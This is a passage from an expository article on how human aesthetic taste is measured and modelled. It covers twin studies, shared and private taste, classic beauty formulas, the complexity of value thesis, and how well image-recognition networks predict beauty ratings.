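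Bignardi and colleagues compared twins' ratings to see whether genes lead people to like the same pictures. Identical twins' ratings correlated at 0.64 on average, fraternal twins' at 0.60 and unrelated pairs' at 0.54. Having the same genes and usually the same childhood home therefore made people only a little more likely to agree about particular pictures. The study also found a genetic influence on how typical people's taste is, but two people can be equally unusual and like completely different things. For abstract images, the shared family environment explained 29% of the differences in typicality.

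Studies of face preference have found similar results. Bignardi and colleagues cite two, which attributed 22% and 30% of the differences between people to genes. Laura Germine, who led the first, says in Psychologie Aktuell's *Is beauty really in the eye of the beholder?* that the experiences that shape these preferences are mostly specific to the individual, even among siblings who grow up together, and may include friendships and the media a person follows. Genes seem to have more influence on how much infants prefer looking at faces over objects. *Infants’ looking preferences for social versus non-social objects reflect genetic variation*, which tracked the eye movements of 536 five-month-old twins, attributed 46% of the differences in this preference to genes.

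However, in twin models, everything that genes and family don't explain is counted as the effect of individual experience, including measurement error. If someone rates a face 4 on Monday and 6 on Friday, that inconsistency will look like an effect of their experience. To tell unusual taste from unreliable ratings, researchers need people to rate the same thing more than once.

### Separating shared taste, private taste and noise

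A person's rating of a picture depends on how much people in general like the picture, how generous the person is with ratings, how the person responds to that particular picture, and chance. *Shared taste* is the part of people's stable judgments on which they agree, and *private taste* is the part peculiar to each person. If Anna likes harbour scenes more than most people do, her liking will still affect her ratings next week, unlike a chance error such as pressing the wrong button.

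Suppose half of a large crowd has Anna's taste and half has Ben's. They rate three pictures from 0 to 10, enough times that the noise averages out.

| Picture | Anna | Ben | Crowd average | Anna's difference from average | Ben's difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 7 | 5 | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Still life | 6 | 4 | 5 | +1 | −1 |
| Abstract | 2 | 6 | 4 | −2 | +2 |

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, measures how much shared and private taste each contribute. The crowd averages are 6, 5 and 4, with a mean of 5, so the variance due to shared taste is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The same calculation on the differences in the last two columns gives a variance due to private taste of (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.

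The psychologist Johannes Hönekopp introduced the *beholder index* to express private taste as a share of all stable taste. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, give two versions of the formula. The first is

*b*₁ = *V*(private) / (*V*(private) + *V*(shared))

where *V* stands for variance. In the example it is 2/(2 + 0.67) = 0.75, so three-quarters of the crowd's stable taste is private. The second version, *b*₂, also counts differences in generosity as private taste, adding them to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. If everyone with Ben's taste gave two extra points to every picture, *b*₁ would remain 0.75 but *b*₂ would be 0.82. The choice between them depends on whether Ben enjoys pictures more than Anna or just uses higher numbers. Specker, Forster and colleagues (2020), in *Warm, lively, rough?*, think the right value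 probably lies between the two.

Suppose each person in the crowd, without those extra points, rates each picture only once, and every rating comes out one point too high or too low at random. This noise adds 1 to the variance, bringing the total to 3.67. Shared taste accounts for 18% of the total, private taste for 55% and noise for 27%. A model that predicted everyone's stable taste perfectly could explain 73% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85, the noise ceiling for predicting individual ratings. A model that gave each picture the same score for everyone could explain only 18%, for a correlation of 0.43.

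Researchers often test a model against average ratings instead. Averaging over many people reduces noise but also hides private taste, because Anna's dislike of the abstract picture cancels out Ben's liking for it. To check how reliable the averages are, researchers can compute their *split-half reliability* by dividing the raters at random into two groups, averaging each group's ratings of every picture and correlating the two sets of averages.

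If twenty people from the imaginary crowd rated a long series of similar pictures, the average ratings of two groups of ten would have a correlation *r* of about 0.69. An average over all twenty is more reliable, and correcting for this with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), gives a reliability of 0.82. The highest correlation a model could reach with the average ratings is the square root of this number, 0.90. This ceiling is higher than the reliability because a perfect model would have no noise, whereas both halves of the crowd do.

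More raters raise this ceiling. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a paper on how safe streets look, estimates a ceiling of 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty. A high ceiling for averages therefore does not mean that people agree. In the imaginary crowd, it reached 0.90 even though three-quarters of stable taste was private. Similarly, in Leder and colleagues' study of real ratings, the average ratings of abstract paintings had a reliability of 0.92, but any two people's ratings correlated at only about 0.2.

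### Faces, landscapes, architecture and art

Leder and colleagues asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces, and to do so again a week later. About half of the women followed their own taste, and their ratings divided up as follows. (Small differences between the two sessions account for the remainder.)

| Source of variation | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
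| Private taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Generosity of the rater | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| **Beholder index *b*₁** | **0.74** | **0.36** |

When women rated how much they themselves liked each picture, private taste accounted for about three-quarters of stable taste in abstract paintings but only about a third in faces. A second group of women judged how much people in general would like each picture. The two groups' average ratings correlated at 0.98 for faces but only 0.64 for paintings, so people seem to know much less about what others like in abstract art. Asking raters to judge for others also lowered the beholder index, which is private taste's share of stable taste, to 0.68 for paintings and 0.27 for faces. Instructions to raters can therefore affect how much private taste a dataset contains.

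These shares also depend on the choice of pictures. If a set includes some very attractive and some very unattractive faces, people will agree about the extremes, which makes shared taste appear larger. Hönekopp found that about half of the stable variation in face ratings was shared. *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic* cites this result and reports even less agreement about voices.

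*Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) compared more kinds of image. Chamberlain puts the agreement between its observers at 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art. These figures are not on the same scale as the beholder index. People were about equally consistent with themselves in every domain, so noise does not explain the differences. The study also measured how much effort people would put into tapping keys to keep a picture on the screen. Agreement on this measure was also highest for faces, followed by landscapes, according to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018).

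Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree about faces and landscapes because judging them has consequences in daily life, for instance when choosing a partner or a place to stay. Judging buildings and paintings rarely has such consequences for most people, so each viewer relies more on personal experience. Alternatively, people may agree when they see the same meaning in a picture. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025) links the greater disagreement over unfamiliar, abstract images to associations that viewers do not share. Since faces and landscapes are both important and easy to interpret, these comparisons cannot separate the two explanations.

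The ranking of domains by how much taste is shared also varies between studies. Bignardi and colleagues found more agreement about scenes than about faces. Differences between individuals accounted for 35% of the variation in ratings of scenes, 44% for faces and 69% for abstract images. Their study and Leder and colleagues', which used different people and pictures, both found the least agreement about abstract images.

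### The limits of a single score

A model that gives each picture one score for everybody can learn only shared taste. If Leder and colleagues' percentages are right, the best such scores would correlate at about 0.40 with individual ratings of abstract paintings and 0.67 with individual ratings of faces. Collecting ratings from more people would not raise these limits. To exceed them, a model would have to use information about the person whose rating it predicts, as personalised models do.

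A single score also hides how much people disagree about a particular picture. *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment* (Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli, 2024) compares two sets of four images with nearly the same average beauty, between 3.5 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Ratings of one set, which included a bookshop and a farm, clustered around the middle, while ratings of the other, which included a bull terrier and a plate of tacos, tended to cluster towards both ends. A model trained on the averages would treat the bookshop and the bull terrier as equally beautiful, although few people may rate the dog near the middle. The researchers picked these images as extreme cases, so they do not show how common such splits are.

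For everyday images and sounds, average taste is at least a rough guide to almost everyone's taste. In *“Taste typicality” is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022) had 200 people rate 88 ordinary images and 88 sounds, such as beaches and doorbells. Some people's tastes were much closer to the average than others', but nobody tended to prefer the things that were rated lower on average. People with unusual taste in images also tended to have unusual taste in sounds.

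In art, the average preference can be the opposite of some people's own. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) reanalysed ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters to find out how people differ as well as how much. The differences for faces could be explained by assuming that people give different amounts of weight to the same qualities. For art, some of the weights had opposite signs, like those that Anna and Ben gave to concreteness. People differed most in how much they liked abstract as opposed to figurative works, and 28% of raters had the opposite preference from the population as a whole. Preferences varied continuously from one side to the other, so these raters did not form a separate group.

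That result came from one group of raters. When 129 university students in Japan and China judged a selection of the same artworks, they differed from one another much less. By a stricter measure, the share of raters whose weights as a whole pointed against the population's was 3.1%, compared with 9.6% in the first group. Higashi could not tell whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale was responsible. How much taste a single score can capture therefore depends on who does the rating as well as on what they rate, so a developer cannot assume that a measurement from one group will hold for another.

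## Whether a short formula can describe beauty

If beauty followed a short formula, programmers could write it into an AI system without collecting ratings. Mathematicians and psychologists have proposed such formulas since at least 1933. Many people who study the risks of advanced AI doubt that a short formula could work, because they think human values in general are too complex.

### The complexity of value thesis

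The thesis comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on these risks. In *Complexity of value*, he asks what it would take to write an AI that does the right things "without further looking at humans". Once its programmers have finished, this AI can't survey people, take their advice or watch what they enjoy, so it must already contain everything it needs to know about what is good. Yudkowsky argues that its preferences would have to contain a large amount of information, and that any simple goal would almost certainly be wrong.

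He measures this information by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. So do the first million digits of pi, which look random, because a short program can compute them. The results of a million coin flips almost certainly have high complexity, since no program much shorter than the list will reproduce them. The choice of programming language makes only a limited difference, because a translator between two languages adds a fixed length. No general method can find the shortest program, so failing to find a short description does not show that none exists.

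The condition about not looking at humans rules out what Yudkowsky calls "meta" solutions, where the code is short because it has the AI learn the rest from people. In a comment on Arbital's *Complexity of value*, the same article on another wiki, he gives the example of an AI that detects ambiguities in its training examples and asks about them. The thesis is therefore compatible with a machine learning taste, and Yudkowsky concludes that complex values require some kind of learning. A network trained on millions of ratings and then cut off from people would meet his condition, but all its learned weights would count towards the length of the specification.

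Beauty is only one of the things people value for their own sake. Yudkowsky borrows a list from the philosopher William Frankena that also includes friendship, freedom and knowledge. A short formula for beauty would therefore not refute the thesis that human values as a whole need a long description, since the other items might still need long descriptions. But if beauty alone needs one, so do human values as a whole.

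Yudkowsky argues that short formulas are unlikely in general because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed even to 990 bytes. But this calculation applies to strings chosen at random, and evolution and learning do not produce tastes at random. Data that isn't random can have a short description. For example, a short law generates tables of planetary positions that fill whole books. The calculation therefore doesn't settle whether beauty has a short formula, but the record of formulas that people have tried is some evidence.

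### Birkhoff's order divided by complexity

In his 1933 book *Aesthetic Measure*, the American mathematician George David Birkhoff tried to capture the old idea that beautiful things have unity in variety. His formula is

*M* = *O* / *C*

where *M* is the aesthetic measure, *O* is order and *C* is complexity. *Aesthetic Responses to Exact Fractals Driven by Physical Complexity* describes how he scored polygons. *C* is the number of straight lines, extended indefinitely, that it takes to cover all the sides. *O* adds points for properties such as mirror symmetry and rotational symmetry, and subtracts points for irregularity.

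A square resting on one side gets 1 point for vertical mirror symmetry, 1 for balance, 2 for rotational symmetry and 2 for fitting a horizontal and vertical grid. Its order is therefore 6. Its complexity is 4, the number of straight lines that contain its sides, so *M* = 6/4 = 1.5. An oblong rectangle loses a point because it has less rotational symmetry, so it scores 5/4 = 1.25. A plus sign has twelve sides, but they lie on only eight lines, so its complexity is 8. If its order is 6, like the square's, it scores 6/8 = 0.75.

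Birkhoff's formula matches the preference for squares that Lee and colleagues found, but not the preference for wide rectangles over tall ones, because it gives both a score of 1.25. It gives a thin strip the same score.

Birkhoff tested the formula mainly against his own sense of beauty, as *On the beauty of vases* explains. The psychologist Hans Eysenck compared it with ratings from a group of people. According to *Comparison of Outlier-Tolerant Models for Measuring Visual Complexity*, his results suggested that order and complexity both increase liking. If so, Birkhoff was wrong to divide by complexity.

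If the division were changed to a multiplication, the formula would still depend only on the object, so it would give every viewer the same score and miss private taste. Goree's *What Does it Take to Cross the Aesthetic Gap?* recounts a different objection from the philosopher Susanne Langer. She argued that measurements of musical sound miss artistic qualities such as the motion listeners hear, because that motion is not in the physical sound. This is a good reason to doubt formulas based on physical measurements, though it has less force against a formula whose inputs come from a model of what people perceive.

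### Berlyne's inverted U

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne related pleasure to how strongly something stimulates the viewer. In a passage from 1970 that *Pragmatic information of aesthetic appraisal* (2024) quotes, he describes a curve that rises to a maximum at moderate stimulation, then falls and eventually becomes negative. For pictures, this means that people should prefer a medium amount of complexity. The simplest curve of this shape is

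liking = *a* + *bx* − *cx*²

where *x* is complexity and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants, with *b* and *c* positive. Liking is greatest when *x* = *b*/2*c*.

Researchers have found inverted U curves in many settings, including the enjoyment of video games. But it is unclear what they should measure as *x*. *Computational and Experimental Approaches to Visual Aesthetics* lists several options, including the number of elements in a picture, the density of its edges and its compressed file size. These measures can rank the same pictures differently. A researcher who chooses both the measure and the position of the peak can make the curve fit many results.

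People also differ considerably in how complexity affects their liking, at least for artificial images, so an average curve may not resemble any one person's. Suppose half of a group rates a simple, a medium and a complex pattern 8, 6 and 1, while the other half rates them 1, 6 and 8. The averages are 4.5, 6 and 4.5, which form an inverted U, even though nobody likes the medium pattern most.

Even one person's preferred level of complexity can change. Berlyne proposed that seeing something repeatedly makes it both easier to take in and more tedious. In one of his studies, repetition made people like simple stimuli less. A formula for liking therefore needs to include the viewer's past experience as well as the picture.

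### Schmidhuber's compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argues in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that the most beautiful of several comparable things is the one that takes the fewest bits to encode, given what the observer already knows. In his theory, a face close to the average of the faces someone has seen is beautiful to that person because the brain needs to store only small deviations from a prototype.

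Beautiful things can still be boring. Schmidhuber therefore defines interestingness *I* separately, as the rate at which beauty *B* changes over time:

*I* ∝ ∂*B*/∂*t*

Suppose a listener needs 1,000 bits to store a melody. She then notices that the second half is the first half played backwards, and now she needs only 550. The melody became interesting while the number of bits was falling, and the drop made it more beautiful. Once she has fully absorbed the pattern, the melody remains beautiful, but she has nothing more to discover in it.

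This definition correctly classes both a dark room and a screen of random noise as boring. The room is extremely simple and the noise provides endless new information, but in neither case can the viewer get any better at compressing what they see.

Research on prototypes gives Schmidhuber's theory some support. *Less is more* notes that people tend to prefer typical examples of many categories, including faces, colours and cars. The evidence on timing is harder to interpret. *Beauty at a glance* found that people reached the same level of pleasure whether they saw an image for one second or thirty. If the pleasure came from compression progress, we might expect it to increase with a longer look, or to decline once the viewer had learned the picture. A steady level would be less surprising if the pleasure came from compressibility itself. The theory includes both quantities, so it is hard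 to say what result would count against it.

Schmidhuber also excludes much of what people call beautiful, including a hot bath on a cold day and a song that someone loves because it recalls a first kiss. He regards these pleasures as external rewards, separate from the reward of learning. This is a large exclusion if Skov and Nadal are right that the pleasure of beauty comes from the same system as other pleasures.

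Yudkowsky cites Schmidhuber's work as a failed attempt to reduce all human value to compression. The 2008 paper makes a narrower claim, because it sets external rewards aside. But Yudkowsky's worry still applies to an AI whose only goal is compression progress. Such a system could endlessly generate number sequences with hidden rules and learn to predict each one, without ever producing anything a person would want to look at.

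### Brielmann and Dayan's two rewards

The psychologist Aenne Brielmann and the computational neuroscientist Peter Dayan combine ease of processing with learning. Brielmann and Dayan (2021), in *Introducing a computational model of aesthetic value*, assume that the brain constantly adjusts itself to process what it sees now and what it will probably see later. In its simplest form, their formula for aesthetic value *A* is

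*A* = *r* + Δ*V*

The first term, *r*, is the immediate sensory reward. The observer's brain has a *system state* *X*, a set of expectations about which stimuli are likely. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that *X* gives to the stimulus *s*:

*r* = log *p*(*s* | *X*)

Familiar and typical things have a high probability, so they are easy to process and have a high *r*.

The second term is the change in *V*, the reward that the observer can expect from future stimuli. Seeing something shifts the system state towards it, and this may leave the observer better or worse prepared. *A computational model of aesthetic value* (2021), a talk by the same researchers, defines *V* as the average future sensory reward, which works out as

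*V* = *K* − KL(*p*ᵀ ‖ *X*)

where *p*ᵀ is the range of stimuli that the observer expects in the long run and *K* is a constant. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly *X* matches *p*ᵀ and is zero when they are identical.

Suppose abstraction is the only feature that matters. A viewer is used to realistic paintings, so her system state centres on 0, but she expects future paintings to be more abstract, centred on 2. Both distributions are bell curves with a variance of 1, and each painting she sees moves her state halfway towards that painting. If we leave out a constant, *r* is minus half the squared distance between the painting and her state.

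| Painting | Abstraction | *r* | Δ*V* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More realistic than she is used to | −1 | −0.50 | −1.13 | −1.63 |
| Familiar | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A little abstract | 1 | −0.50 | +0.88 | +0.38 |
| Very abstract | 2 | −2.00 | +1.50 | −0.50 |

She likes the slightly abstract painting most, so the model produces an inverted U without assuming one. The unusually realistic painting is just as unfamiliar to her, but it moves her away from what she expects to see. The model can also describe repeated viewing. If each painting moved her state only a quarter of the way, she would like the slightly abstract one more over the first four viewings, as it became easier to process, and then less, as she had less to learn from it.

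Similarly, people tend to like things more after seeing them several times, but only up to a point, a pattern known as the *mere-exposure effect*. *Developing a comprehensive model of aesthetic choice* (2023), the project's final report on the website of the DFG, Germany's main research funder, says that a simple version of the model reproduced the shape of this effect. The model also fitted earlier data on how people rate symmetric and complex patterns after long exposure. These results are encouraging, but fitting existing data is easier than predicting new data.

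Brielmann and her student Max Berentelg helped to design a new experiment in which 59 people rated 55 images of dogs that an algorithm had made by blending breeds. The model, using features from networks trained to recognise images, predicted individuals' ratings with a median correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.01 for predictions from the group's average. The model also explained on average 17% more of the variation when it processed the images in the order each person had seen them than in random orders, as we would expect if people's taste changed during the experiment.

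The near-zero result for the average implies that people hardly agreed about these dogs. On faces, where people's tastes overlap more, the average would be much harder to beat. The learning effect may also be limited to sets of similar images, since *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* found that presentation order did not affect ratings in a diverse set. Like Schmidhuber's theory, the formula has no separate term for personal associations.

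### Tests of the learning theory

According to the theory that aesthetic pleasure is a signal of learning, people should most enjoy things at the edge of what they know. Testing this requires some control over what people know, so Vessel, Frankel and colleagues (2025), in *Testing a Learning Theory of Aesthetic Appeal Using Category Learning*, taught 24 people to tell apart two painters with similar styles, Henri Martin and Alfred Sisley. The researchers chose the pair from a map of paintings built by a neural network that estimates how similar images look to people. Each participant trained on paintings from only half of the relevant part of the map. In each of 360 trials, they saw one painting by each artist side by side, with the artists' names underneath.

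On another day the participants judged 80 paintings. They named the right artist for 82% of the paintings they had trained on, 76.5% of new ones from the same half of the map and 72.7% of new ones from the other half. They found new paintings just outside the training region more unique than those farther away, so the training had changed how they saw the pictures. Aesthetic ratings correlated more strongly with uniqueness (0.33) than with familiarity (0.15).

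These correlations fit the idea that people like things that are both new and relatable, but the test is indirect. The same people rated uniqueness and appeal, and may have called a painting unique partly because they liked it. The theory's central prediction is that liking peaks at the edge of the training region, and the researchers do not report such a peak. They have started training neural networks on the same paintings to stand in for each participant's knowledge, and are still looking for a measure from these networks that matches human ratings.

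### Counting active neurons

The shortest proposal so far only counts active artificial neurons. *Less is more* reported that people prefer images that produce less activity in visual cortex. The researchers first showed a neural network called VGG19 4,914 photographs, each with an enjoyment rating averaged over about 50 people, and counted how many of its artificial neurons each photograph activated. They treated this count as an estimate of the energy a brain would need to process the image.

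Images that activated fewer of the network's neurons had slightly higher ratings, with a correlation of −0.16. Only 18 of 1,000 copies of the network with random weights had a stronger negative correlation. Training the network to recognise objects and scenes had therefore made the number of active neurons a better predictor of the ratings.

The researchers then gave each layer of the network its own weight. The weighted sum correlated with people's ratings at 0.37 and explained 13.3% of the variation. The untrained networks had an average correlation of 0.23 and never exceeded 0.29, so a fair part of the accuracy did not depend on training. This version is a weaker test of the energy hypothesis, because activity could in principle raise the predicted rating in some layers and lower it in others.

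Brain scans of four people showed a weaker version of the same tendency. In the visual regions with a significant effect, the correlations ranged from −0.03 to −0.10, and one region involved in recognising objects showed no relationship. Combining the regions raised the correlation with ratings to about 0.19. The researchers acknowledge that energy use may vary with an image's complexity, and that only an experiment that changes the two separately could show that energy itself matters. A preference for low energy use also can't fully explain what people like, since they don't enjoy staring at a blank wall. The researchers suggest that this preference explains the falling side of Berlyne's curve and that some benefit of stimulation, such as gaining information, explains the rising side.

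### Short formulas that depend on a model of perception

The rule "count the active neurons" takes a few lines of code, but only for someone who already has VGG19, a network with about 144 million learned weights. To write the rule from scratch, a programmer would have to include those weights or everything needed to learn them.

Mathematicians capture this difference with *conditional* Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one object when given access to another, whose length isn't counted. Someone who has a book can reproduce a page from the instruction "copy page 40", but someone without the book needs the full text of the page. Similarly, a description of beauty could be long if written from scratch but short given a rich model of perception.

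The more successful formulas all depend on information from people that the formula itself doesn't contain. Brielmann and Dayan's equation fits on one line, but its system state *X* contains what a person has learned over a lifetime of looking. Iigaya and colleagues needed fewer than twenty weights per person, but human judges had to supply some of the feature scores. Birkhoff's formula needs only measurements and some rules for scoring symmetry, and it has the poorest record.

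This makes the complexity of value thesis less discouraging for beauty than it first appears. An AI that deals with the visible world needs a detailed model of it anyway, and networks trained only to recognise images already contain much of the information needed to predict ratings. Describing shared taste might then take fairly little additional information. Private taste would take more, because *X* and *p*ᵀ differ from person to person and the AI would have to learn them by observing people, which Yudkowsky's condition forbids.

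A short formula would also have to be accurate. The count of active neurons leaves most of the variation in ratings unexplained, even with a separate weight for each layer. Yudkowsky argues that value is fragile, meaning that a specification missing a small part could lose most of what people care about. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* compares this to dialling nine of the ten digits in a friend's phone number correctly, which does not connect you to someone 90% like your friend. Whether taste is this fragile depends on how an AI uses the formula. An approximation could be good enough for sorting holiday photographs but still be a poor goal for a system that can create any image.

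### Limits on complexity

Some writers on AI safety argue that human values can't be too complex because human brains produce them. They reason that people can only care about things they can think about, so nobody can have values beyond human comprehension. Critics reply that people often judge without understanding and find reasons afterwards, as a museum visitor may do when looking at a still life.

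Defenders of the limit can count the visitor's unconscious processing as part of her ability to comprehend. The argument is then sound, but the limit it sets is very high. Schmidhuber estimates that the brain has roughly 10¹⁰ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and assumes that each connection stores at most 6 bits, which gives a total of 6 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 75 terabytes. The human genome holds less than one gigabyte, so the inborn part of taste has a much lower limit, but even that is far more than a few simple rules would need. Taste may use much less information than these limits allow, but the size of the brain is no reason to expect a short formula.

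The computer engineer Wei Dai has pointed out that complex values need not lead to a complex future. He imagines an alien with every ordinary human value and one additional, much stronger desire, to fill the universe with matter that experiences intense pleasure. As long as it cannot do this, the alien behaves much like a person. If it gave its values to an extremely powerful AI, the AI would make the universe simple and repetitive, even though those values are at least as complex as ours.

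Dai suspects that most human values may be easy to satisfy, and that only a few would remain unsatisfied even with the resources of a whole galaxy, so those few might shape most of the future. He offers this as a possibility to investigate, and notes that it assumes values simply add up. If beauty were worth little without someone free to enjoy it, for example, an AI could not pursue beauty and ignore freedom.

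The same distinction applies to one person's taste. The visitor's preferences might take millions of numbers to describe, yet a system that always showed her its highest-scoring picture could show her the same one every day. To avoid this, the system would have to model how her liking changes as she looks, as Brielmann and Dayan's model does.

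## Predicting beauty with networks trained only to recognise images

Networks can learn to recognise images without being given beauty ratings, so researchers can use them to test how much ordinary visual processing can account for what people like. Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 180 networks in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*. The best of them accounted for most of the reliable variation in people's average ratings.

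### How the read-out works

The researchers used two sets of pictures. OASIS, a public collection, has 900 images of people, animals, objects and scenes. One group of 751 people had rated the images for beauty, and another 822 had rated them for valence (how positive or negative an image feels) and arousal (how strongly it stirs the viewer). The second set, from Vessel and colleagues' study of shared taste, has 562 images of art, faces, landscapes, and building interiors and exteriors. These had been rated only for beauty.

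For each layer of each network, the procedure was the same:

1. Run every picture through the network and record the layer's activity as a list of numbers. If the list is very long, compress it to 5,830 numbers in a way that roughly preserves how far apart the pictures are.
2. Set one picture aside. Find the weights that bring a weighted sum of the numbers closest to people's average ratings of the other pictures.
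3. Use these weights to predict the rating of the picture set aside.
4. Repeat this for every picture, then correlate the predictions with the real ratings.

The weighted sum is called a *linear read-out*, and fitting it does not change the network. The read-out has the same form as the model that Iigaya and colleagues fitted to ratings of paintings, but it uses thousands of features that the network learned instead of 18 that the researchers chose.

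With more weights than pictures, a weighted sum could match any set of ratings perfectly, even random ones, and still predict nothing. The researchers therefore used *ridge regression*, which looks for the weights *w* that minimise

Σ(rating − prediction)² + *λ* Σ*w*²

The second term penalises large weights, so the fit relies on patterns that recur across many pictures. A larger *λ* makes the penalty stronger. Each network's score is the correlation for its best layer. Choosing the layer by the same correlation slightly inflates the scores, though untrained networks had the same advantage.

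### Explainable variance explained

Most of the main results come from 72 networks trained to name objects in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Their predictions correlated with average beauty ratings at 0.746 for OASIS and 0.671 for the second set.

To compare these figures, we need to know how well any model could do. Conwell and colleagues use *explainable variance explained*, the share of the reliable variation in ratings that a model predicts:

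EVE = *r*² / *r*ₛₚₗᵢₜ²

Here *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual ratings, and *r*ₛₚₗᵢₜ is the split-half reliability of the average ratings. For beauty in OASIS, the reliability is as high as 0.989 because each average combines about a hundred people's ratings. The average network's correlation is 0.746, so it explains 0.746² / 0.989² = 0.57, or about 57%, of the variance that a perfect model could explain.

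This formula gives somewhat high results. Since the noise ceiling is the square root of the reliability, a stricter calculation would divide *r*² by the reliability, not its square. For OASIS the result barely changes (0.56). The second set's ratings are less reliable (0.862), so the stricter calculation lowers its result from 0.61 to 0.52.

In OASIS, the average network explained 51% for arousal and 45% for valence. The networks did best on beauty. Some psychologists regard arousal and valence as basic bodily feelings and beauty as something that requires thought, and on that view we might expect networks without bodies or thoughts to do worst on beauty.

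The average network's predictions were also closer to the group's beauty ratings than 74% of individual raters were in OASIS, and closer than every rater in the second set. The researchers had fitted the network's read-out to the group average, whereas the raters were giving their own opinions, so this doesn't make the network a better judge of beauty than people.

### What the networks had to learn

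A large network has so many features that some might predict ratings by chance, even without training. To check this, the researchers compared each of the 72 networks with an untrained version that had random weights. No untrained version predicted any kind of rating better than its trained counterpart, and the differences were very large.

Deep layers predicted beauty best. The best layer was on average 96% of the way through the network for OASIS and 89% for the second set. The correlation rose by about 0.42 from the first layer to the last. Early layers respond to edges and colours, while later ones respond to objects and scenes, so simple image statistics explain only part of the result.

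The task a network was trained on also affected how well it predicted beauty. The researchers compared 24 networks with the same design and the same training pictures, about 4.5 million indoor scenes. Each was trained on a different task, such as finding edges, estimating depth or naming objects. The best two predictors in both image sets were the network trained to recognise objects and the one trained to recognise scenes. But all 24 did considerably worse than networks of the same design trained on the more varied pictures in ImageNet, perhaps because indoor scenes taught them little about subjects such as coastlines and faces.

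Object labels are a form of human knowledge, and they might explain why these networks can predict beauty. A network that has learned to tell spiders from flowers already separates many unpleasant things from pleasant ones. Conwell and colleagues therefore tested 22 *self-supervised* networks, which learn from unlabelled pictures. These did as well as the networks trained on labels, with an average correlation of 0.688 compared with 0.685. This shows that explicit labels are unnecessary, but categories could still have an influence, because self-supervised networks also learn to group similar objects.

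The best network trained without captions learned to name objects in 14 million labelled ImageNet pictures. It explained 73% of the explainable variance, averaged over the three OASIS ratings and the beauty ratings of the second set. The best self-supervised network explained 69%, a difference within the margin of error.

### CLIP and the contribution of language

OpenAI's *CLIP* (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining) learns from pictures with captions. It has two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture's list becomes similar to its own caption's list and different from those of other captions. To match a picture with "fishing boats on a misty morning" rather than "a crowded marina in August", the image network has to detect details such as mist and crowds, which it would not need to label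 both pictures "boat".

Conwell and colleagues raised the best result from 73% to 87% with the image half of CLIP alone. Language may not explain the whole improvement, because CLIP had also learned from 400 million pictures, far more than most of the other networks. Its captions probably contained opinions, and a network that learns to match sunsets with the words "a beautiful sunset" has received something close to a beauty rating. OpenAI has not released the training data, so the researchers could not check how common such captions were.

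They found a fairer test in nine networks from Facebook that had all learned from the same 15 million captioned pictures. The networks came in three sizes, and each size had learned in three ways:

- *SimCLR* ignores the captions. It learns to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of the same picture, such as two different crops, and different outputs for different pictures.
- CLIP-style training only matches pictures with captions.
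- *SLIP* does both.

Learning to match pictures with captions had no consistent advantage over learning from pictures alone. It changed the share of explainable variance by +0.041 in the small networks, −0.009 in the medium ones and +0.046 in the large ones. SLIP did better than either method at every size.

A companion paper, *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues, 2024), reached a similar result for OASIS beauty ratings alone. SLIP explained 6.7 percentage points more than SimCLR on average, while CLIP-style training explained only 1 point more, which was within the margin of error. Captions therefore seem to help when added to visual learning, but most of the predictive power comes from the pictures. OpenAI's largest CLIP network did much better than any of the nine, probably in good part because of the number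 and variety of its training pictures.

The companion paper also tested how much of a picture's beauty survives in a verbal description. A program wrote a caption for each OASIS picture, and a language model turned the caption into numbers. The researchers then fitted a read-out to these numbers as they had for images. They repeated this with other captioning programs and language models, with results such as these:

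| Input to the read-out | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|
| Image features from CLIP | 83% |
| Counts of the words in a simple caption | 19% |
| The same caption, processed by the language model GPT-2 | 39% |
| A better caption, processed by a larger version of GPT-2 | 48% |
| The better caption, processed by a model built to represent sentences | 60% |

GPT-2 did much better than word counts, so how words combine matters as well as which words are used. Giving the read-out both the image features and the caption worked no better than giving it the image features alone. This is unsurprising, because the program had written the caption from those same features, so the caption could not contain anything new about the picture.

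Conwell and colleagues suggest that the gap between image and caption could measure how far beauty is *ineffable*, or impossible to put into words. For now, the gap is best treated as an upper limit on that ineffability. Better captions and language models had already cut it from 44 points to 23. The captions came from programs that are now several years old, and a skilled writer might narrow the gap further.

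Language may also matter because people sometimes judge whether a picture fits a description. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) compared pairs of images that shared a caption and found that the features of the image people preferred matched the caption's features more closely. This could mean that language models capture something about visual appeal, but the raters may have preferred the picture that better illustrated the caption.

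### Faces, art and individual taste

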